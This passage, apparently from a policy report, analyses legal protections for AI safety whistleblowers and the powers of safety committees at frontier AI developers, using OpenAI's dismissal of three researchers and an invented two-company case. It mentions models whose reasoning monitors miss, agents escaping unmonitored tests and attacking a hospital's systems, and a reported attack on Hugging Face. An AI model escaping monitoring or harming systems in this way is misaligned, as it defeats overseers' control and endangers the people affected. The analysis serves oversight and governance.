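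Location causes another difficulty. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and a director of a Delaware company who lives in San Francisco might not find a European court willing to hear the case. A director of the same developer's Irish subsidiary would be in a much better position. Ireland's law also protects reports of dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if no EU law has been broken and the danger is outside Ireland.

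### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, two days after the Accord was signed, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that, according to the company, they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, later warned the safety committee in a letter that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

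The dismissals followed a leak investigation. In early September, The Information reported that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of revealing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

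All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The researchers describe different explanations from OpenAI:

- Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He says the company told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong.
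- Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed the company's secrets.
- Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she says she reported it immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

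OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves its complaint about her unclear. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment.

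Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that OpenAI's public statement of 9 October referred to a "breach of trust" but gave no details. Korbak believes the real reason he was fired was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

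A company is entitled to investigate a leak of its model designs, and the leak gives OpenAI a plausible motive for the dismissals other than silencing critics. But OpenAI has published no evidence against the three, and they say it gave them no written reasons. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), an opinion piece by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. That criticism would be unfair if the three had disclosed secrets they were not allowed to share, which is disputed.

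No public finding has settled the dispute over the dismissals. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, including what the researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The researchers had also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but ITPro reported that METR was among the four assessors OpenAI chose in November.

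SB 53 might protect the warnings Korbak gave his managers, if he reasonably believed they concerned a catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect conversations with METR or Redwood, because neither is among the recipients the law covers. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act does not apply while OpenAI is private. The Dodd-Frank Act would apply only if Korbak had reported to the SEC, and neither side has mentioned such a report.

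Developers could prevent many such disputes by telling staff in writing what they can discuss with assessors, and through which apps. Anthropic partly did this under its October agreement with METR, when it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model designs.

### Company policies on raising concerns

OpenAI had much harsher rules in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for, among other things, an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

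The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best recent comparison of developers. A panel of seven experts graded AI companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up.

| Developer | Governance grade |
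|---|---|
| Anthropic | B |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | F |

The index does not cover Nvidia. OpenAI's grade predates the October dismissals, so it might be lower now.

A company can have a good written policy and still treat critics badly. The panel found Meta's policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025, Meta persuaded an arbitrator to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former executive, from promoting a memoir that criticized the company.

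OpenAI publishes its *Raising Concerns Policy*, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report violations to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. Reports about that officer would go to one or more directors. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns.

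It is unclear whether staff at any developer have a guaranteed right to contact the board's safety committee, or Anthropic's trustees, directly. Some have done so informally. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with an OpenAI board member before his dismissal, and the three researchers later addressed their letter to the safety committee. US securities law already requires listed companies to have a procedure for staff to raise accounting concerns anonymously with the audit committee. A developer could easily extend that procedure to safety concerns and send them to the safety committee.

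### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect people who report dangers even when no existing law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties.

Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger that AI may pose to public safety. The last category describes an unremedied failure almost exactly, so an engineer could report that the deadline for fixing the escaped model had passed without having to identify a misled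 investor.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the Senate bill would protect reports made to Congress, the Justice Department or the person's employer, among others. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay. The bill offers no rewards for reporting. Legal 500 puts the time limit for claims at six years.

It does not cover directors, so a safety committee member would still need another source of protection. It could also leave out an assessor who is a contractor's employee rather than a contractor. Congress could fix both problems by copying the EU's list of protected people.

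The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 outside groups sent a letter supporting the bill to the chair of the Senate committee handling it. According to the announcement, AI companies allegedly use restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements that discourage current and former employees from reporting. Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending in early November.

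The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. Because the bill has sponsors from both parties, it has a fair chance of being reintroduced, but it would have to go through the legislative process again from the start.

### The order that preserves most protection

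Anyone thinking of reporting should first consult their own lawyer. Copying more documents than the report needs is risky, since the company could treat the copying as a separate offence.

For an employee of a listed developer in California, the safest order is usually:

1. Report the failure in writing to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate it. Name the law or published safety commitment that the company appears to have broken. An anonymous report offers some secrecy, but it makes it harder to prove later that the company knew who had sent it.
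2. If investors may have been misled, send a written report to the SEC on the same day. Waiting for the company's answer leaves a period without Dodd-Frank protection.
3. If the company does not act, report the danger or the broken commitment to the California Attorney General. The law allows an employee to do this first if the danger is urgent.
4. If the company retaliates, file a Sarbanes–Oxley complaint with the US Department of Labor within 180 days.

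Suppose a safety engineer reports to a manager on 1 April 2027, the day after the deadline for fixing the escaped model, and the company dismisses the engineer on 15 April. A Sarbanes–Oxley complaint would be due by 12 October. Writing to the SEC in May would be too late to gain Dodd-Frank protection against that dismissal. At OpenAI, only the first three of the four steps would be available.

A US director should first ask the board or committee to authorise a report, and should check the indemnification agreement before reporting without permission. If the company has misled investors, the SEC is the safest outside recipient because of Rule 21F-17. Otherwise, the director can report a suspected breach of state law confidentially to the California Attorney General. Federal trade secrets law offers some protection for such a report, but the director could still face a claim for disloyalty.

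Before starting work, outside assessors should get a contract clause that allows them to report serious dangers to the safety committee and to named regulators. Without such a clause, an assessor should normally go to the committee first. In New York, employees and individual contractors generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety.

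In the EU, a person making a report can use the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority, with the same protection either way. A national authority has three months to respond, or six in justified cases, and the directive generally protects disclosure to the press or public only if no appropriate action follows in that time. It also protects earlier disclosure if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or if the authority is likely to conceal the evidence or is working with the company.

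## Private developers, and one failure followed through two companies

OpenAI is the only signatory of the Accord whose shares do not trade on an exchange. If a member of its safety committee resigned over an overdue repair, OpenAI would not have to tell the public why. A private developer also differs from a listed one in these ways:

- It files no annual or quarterly reports with the SEC and no Form 8-K when something important happens.
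- No exchange requires it to have independent directors.
- It needs no audit committee, so none of its directors has a statutory right to hire lawyers at the company's expense.
- The Sarbanes–Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers mostly leaves out its staff.

A large company can't always stay private in this sense. Under the Securities Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must start filing public reports once 2,000 people hold a class of its shares, or 500 people who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. Employees who received their shares as pay don't count, so a developer can have thousands of staff shareholders without having to file.

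### Rules that apply without a listing

The state AI laws apply to private developers too. A private Delaware company's directors have the same duty of oversight as a listed company's, and its shareholders can ask for minutes and sue.

The ban on securities fraud also covers private sales of shares. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million by misleading investors about its technology. A developer would run a similar risk if it told investors in a funding round that it monitored all its internal tests while its safety committee's minutes showed that some went unmonitored. The SEC can also penalise a private company for gagging agreements, as it did with Monolith.

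Staff are also investors. Under the SEC's Rule 701, a private company that sells employees more than $10 million of shares within 12 months must give them financial statements and a description of the risks. Frontier developers can easily pass that threshold. A safety committee can ask the company's lawyers to correct these disclosures, just as a committee at a listed company can ask for changes to the annual report. The disclosures are confidential, but many of the employees who read them will know whether they are accurate.

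Regulators can also demand records. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the company's first year under its agreement with California, the FTC demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, when both were private. A part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act that applies to private as well as public companies makes it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify records to obstruct a federal investigation. Anyone who deleted a committee's finding after such a demand would therefore risk prosecution.

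### Contracts that do some of the same work

The standard US venture capital agreements give major investors in a private company annual and quarterly accounts, the right to inspect the company's books, and often a seat on the board. Delaware courts generally let an investor see what its director sees when everyone understands that the director represents that investor. A committee can therefore tell a major investor about a failure confidentially through that director, and the SEC's rule against selective disclosure doesn't apply.

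These agreements concern money, though. They usually let investors veto new shares, large debts and a sale of the company, and they let management withhold trade secrets, so an investor who cares about safety has to ask for more. Since August 2024, Delaware's statute has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without the approval of a named person or body. An investor could use this to require the safety committee's consent before the company restarts tests that were stopped.

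Loan agreements can be stricter. They commonly require the borrower to obey the law, tell the lender promptly about a default, and fix many kinds of breach within about 30 days. If the borrower misses that deadline, the lender can demand repayment. A large developer that ignores its published safety framework is breaking California law, so it might also be breaking its loan agreement. But the promise to obey the law often covers only violations that could seriously damage the business, and a gap in monitoring may not qualify.

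Customers' contracts mostly protect customers' data. A hospital's contract may require the developer to tell it within days if someone steals its records, but will rarely require the developer to disclose that it runs unmonitored tests on an unreleased model. A large customer could ask for that requirement when it renews its contract.

Government contracts bring private developers under some additional public law. Defence contractors must report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects systems holding protected defence information. Federal law also protects contractors' employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, Congress or a responsible manager, among others. OpenAI has a contract with the Pentagon, so its engineers may have this protection even though most of Sarbanes–Oxley does not apply to them. The protection probably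 doesn't cover outside directors, because they are not employees.

### OpenAI's unusually strong substitutes

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general replace several of the exchange rules. They require a majority of the board, and every member of its audit, compensation and nominating committees, to be independent. On paper, this is stricter than the Nasdaq rules that let Anthropic's president sit on the company's nominating committee.

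OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission, which partly replaces an annual report to investors. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report, due around the end of October 2026, to explain when the safety committee had delayed releases and how the committee heard about incidents. The agreement doesn't require OpenAI to disclose either. The campaign also found no public confirmation that the three independent committees exist, and pointed out that OpenAI's board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

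Under charity law, OpenAI's committee can turn to the Delaware Attorney General. The Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. Delaware also secured the nonprofit's continued access to the company's research and intellectual property, according to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. A committee member could cite that access when asking for a test's logs.

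The main weakness is still that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That seems fair for the board as a whole, though OpenAI's committee has a contract, a state agreement and an official supervisor, which is more than most private developers' committees could expect.

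### Mistral and Safe Superintelligence

The French developer Mistral and the US developer Safe Superintelligence (SSI) are not among the six signatories Mascellino lists, so neither has promised under the Accord to have a safety committee.

Mistral is a simplified joint-stock company, a French type of company that must have a president but doesn't need a board of directors. Its founding documents specify who else has power. When the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, it received a seat on Mistral's strategic committee. ASML can raise a safety failure there, but the committee only advises the company and cannot order a halt.

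French and EU law make up for some of this. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, and EU whistleblower law covers its shareholders and outside directors. French auditors must report crimes they discover to the public prosecutor, even at private companies. Elected staff representatives can also warn the employer that its products or production methods seriously threaten public health or the environment. If they disagree with the employer's answer, or nothing happens within a month, they can go to the prefect, the state's local representative. This procedure would suit an overdue repair if the failure threatened public health, but it might not cover a model that breaks into computers.

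SSI could have far weaker outside checks. Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI chief scientist, founded it with two others in 2024 and said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence. That removes the temptation to rush a product out but also keeps revenue low. SSI could therefore train an extremely powerful model without becoming a "large" developer, so the state laws' framework requirement and fines would not apply to it. It announced no safety committee when it launched, and it has no nonprofit parent overseen by a charity regulator. Much would then depend on its contracts with investors, which outsiders can't read.

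Smaller developers may also find it hard to copy what larger ones do. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the federal framework for reviewing frontier models was unpublished.

### What a listing adds and removes

OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It plans to list next year but has set no date (NTV, *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat*, 2026). A confidential draft does not count as a filing under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The auditor's duty to report illegal acts would start when OpenAI filed publicly, and most other duties of a listed company would start when it sold its shares.

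A stock market listing would reveal conflicts of interest that now come out mainly through lawsuits. Listed companies must describe transactions above $120,000 in which a director or executive has a material interest. *OpenAI Report Card* says documents from the Musk trial show that Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion OpenAI contract. D'Angelo was on the safety committee in 2024. A pause in training could reduce demand for chips. Owning the shares doesn't prove that a director would vote badly, but outsiders could judge the conflict better if OpenAI had to disclose it regularly.

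A listing also removes some checks on a developer. Investors' contractual rights to information and board seats normally end when a company goes public, and their special shares, which carry vetoes, become ordinary ones. A developer that raises money privately has to keep a few large investors happy. OpenAI had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking, NTV reports, and is on course to use up $45 billion of cash this year. An investor offering billions could insist that the developer fix a safety failure, whereas no single buyer has much influence after a listing as large as Anthropic's.

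New shareholders may not gain any influence either. Anthropic warns in its filing that they generally cannot affect the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reports. One exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their controlling share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of shares.

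Planning to go public can make it harder for a company to pause, even before its shares trade. According to NTV, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in early December 2026 that going public would bring closer scrutiny of its business results and that most projects should aim to deliver within about six months. OpenAI had just missed its internal revenue target by about 20%. A stop order on a major product would be especially unwelcome at such a time, although OpenAI's directors may not put shareholders' interests first in a safety decision.

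Contractual safety rights can survive a listing because the company that signed the contract remains the same legal entity, but someone could end or rewrite them in the process. Companies usually adopt a new certificate of incorporation when they list. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's veto and the 21 days' notice to the attorneys general protect the nonprofit's special shares, but the safety committee's approval right is in a separate, unpublished contract. Only people who have read that contract know whether the right ends automatically on a listing, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that it doesn't.

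The listing should resolve that question, because SEC rules require a company to file its material contracts with its public registration statement. A contract with the shareholder that appoints the directors would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI could redact parts of the contract, but the attorneys general and investors would have time to object before any shares were sold.

### The same failure at two companies

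This example uses two invented developers, one listed and one private, that are alike in every other way. Both are Delaware corporations based in California with billions of dollars in revenue. At each, a founder is chief executive and holds most of the shareholder votes. Each has a nine-member board and a three-member safety committee. The committee can pause internal tests, but the board can overrule it. Neither committee's charter authorises it to report to a regulator.

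Both companies promise in their published safety frameworks to monitor every internal test of a model's hacking skills. On Monday 1 March 2027 (day 0), an outside assessor reports that the monitoring system does not cover test runs launched through an older scheduling tool. In a similar real case, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

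Each committee allows 14 days for a repair and requires a person to supervise the affected runs in the meantime. The repair passes if the monitors catch all 100 rule violations that the assessor plants in test runs. Events are the same at both companies until day 18.

| Day | Decision | Document | Who is informed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | The committee records the finding and sets the deadline | Finding in the minutes | Full board, founder, general counsel | Committee charter, under Delaware law |
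| 1 | The general counsel concludes that no incident report is due, but that the company is breaking its framework | Written legal advice | Committee and board | State AI laws |
| 14 (15 March) | The monitors miss nine of the 100 violations, and the committee pauses the runs by two votes to one | Assessor's note and stop order | Full board, head of research | Committee charter |
| 15 | The board reverses the order by seven votes to two and ends the supervision | Minutes showing each vote | Committee, founder | The board's power over its committees |
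| 16 | The two dissenting directors appeal to the founder as controlling holder | Two-page letter | Founder | None needed, as the founder is also a director |
| 18 (19 March) | The founder refuses. **The internal route ends** | Written answer, or a note of the conversation | Full board | The founder's majority of the votes |

Because the board received legal advice on day 1, seven directors are knowingly letting the company break state law from day 15. That is much harder to defend in a shareholders' suit than a slow repair. The dissenters should point this out before the vote.

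At the listed developer, the two directors can now use the disclosure rules.

| Day | Decision at the listed developer | Document | Who is informed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (22 March) | The dissenters ask whether the annual report's description of monitoring is misleading | Memo with the date of the finding | Audit committee, chief financial officer, securities lawyers | SEC rules on disclosure procedures |
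| 23 | One dissenter reports the broken framework | Letter without legal advice or technical secrets | California Attorney General, and the SEC if the company misled investors | SB 53; SEC Rule 21F-17 for the SEC report only |
| 28 (29 March) | The other dissenter resigns over the missed deadline | Resignation letter | The company | Director's right to resign |
| 32 (2 April) | The company announces the resignation | Form 8-K with the letter attached | All investors | Item 5.02 |
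| 38 (8 April) | A pension fund asks for the minutes | Written demand | The company | Section 220 of Delaware law |
| 45 (15 April) | The company has not replied, so the fund can go to court. **The investor route ends without a change of control**, because the founder can outvote everyone | Court petition | Delaware Court of Chancery | Section 220 |

No regular financial report is due in this period. If the annual report came out just before day 0, the next quarterly report would be due on 10 May (day 70). Without the resignation, investors might hear nothing by day 45.

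At the private developer, the dissenters have to rely on contracts.

| Day | Decision at the private developer | Document | Who is informed | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (22 March) | The dissenters ask which contracts require the company to give notice of the failure | List of notice clauses | General counsel, chief financial officer | Investor, loan, customer and government contracts |
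| 22 | The lead investor's representative on the board briefs the investor | Copy of the finding, in confidence | Lead investor | The investor's agreement with the company |
| 23 | One dissenter reports the broken framework | Letter without legal advice or technical secrets | California Attorney General, and the SEC if the company misled investors | SB 53; SEC Rule 21F-17 for the SEC report only |
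| 28 (29 March) | The other dissenter resigns. **The route to public disclosure ends** | Resignation letter | The board | No duty to publish it |
| 30 (31 March) | The lead investor refuses to join the next funding round until the repair passes | Letter to the board | Founder and board | The investor's freedom not to invest |
| 45 (15 April) | The founder raises the money elsewhere. **The investor route ends** | New investment agreement | New investors | The ban on securities fraud |

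The private company's lead investor learns of the failure ten days before the listed company's shareholders do, and can offer or withhold funding. That could make the private route faster, but it works only if the company needs the funding and the investor cares whether the failure is fixed. If the company is profitable, or investors are competing to buy its shares, the founder can ignore the letter.

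The regulators' route stays open at both companies after the founder refuses, but it is slow. California sued OpenAI about three months after announcing its investigation. If the unmonitored runs carry the 1 in 1,000 daily risk from the earlier example, the chance of a serious loss in the 30 days between the board's vote and day 45 is 3%. Neither timetable is reliably fast enough to stop the tests in time unless the committee can issue a stop order that the board can't reverse.

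A private developer controlled by a nonprofit, like OpenAI, might have one. If the committee's contract covered internal tests, the company's board could not reverse the order on day 15. Management would have to ask the nonprofit's board to overrule its own committee. If the nonprofit's board did that on day 18, the internal route would end there instead. A committee member could then write to the California Attorney General, who supervises the nonprofit, from a safer position than the dissenters in the tables.

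### If someone is hurt on day 10

Suppose that on Thursday 11 March, day 10, the person supervising the tests misses an escape. The model's agents disable a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. The developer realises the same day that its model was responsible. A loss of control that injures someone is a critical safety incident under all three state laws, so the company must now report it whether or not the founder agrees.

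| Day | Deadline | Listed | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (12 March) | Tell an appropriate authority, if anyone is still at imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| 13 (14 March) | Report to New York and Illinois | Yes | Yes |
| 15 (16 March) | Report to the EU AI Office, if the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the EU's rules cover the model | Yes | Yes |
| 17 (18 March) | File a Form 8-K, if the company decided on day 11 that it had suffered a material cybersecurity incident | Yes | No |
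| 25 (26 March) | Report to California | Yes | Yes |

The committee should pause the runs on day 10, before its own deadline, because none of these reports would stop them. A disruption of critical infrastructure could bring the EU deadline forward to day 12. Contracts may also require the private developer to notify its lenders, insurers and customers.

The deadlines would fall later if the company didn't know at first that its model was responsible, which is quite likely when nobody was monitoring the runs properly. OpenAI took at least ten days from the start of the Hugging Face campaign to connect it with its own agents. With the same delay here, the company would find out on day 20. The reports to New York and Illinois would then be due on day 23, and the one to California on day 35.

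The type of harm matters as much as the date. If the agents had cost the hospital $50 million but injured nobody, the state deadlines would probably not apply, and the committee would have only its 14-day deadline and the steps in the earlier tables.

The directors' own legal position depends on when the harm happens. If the patient is injured on day 10, they can say that they had recorded the problem, ordered supervision and given engineers two weeks to fix it, which is probably a good defence. If the injury happens on day 30, the minutes would show that seven directors had ended the supervision and restarted the tests after hearing that the company was breaking the law.
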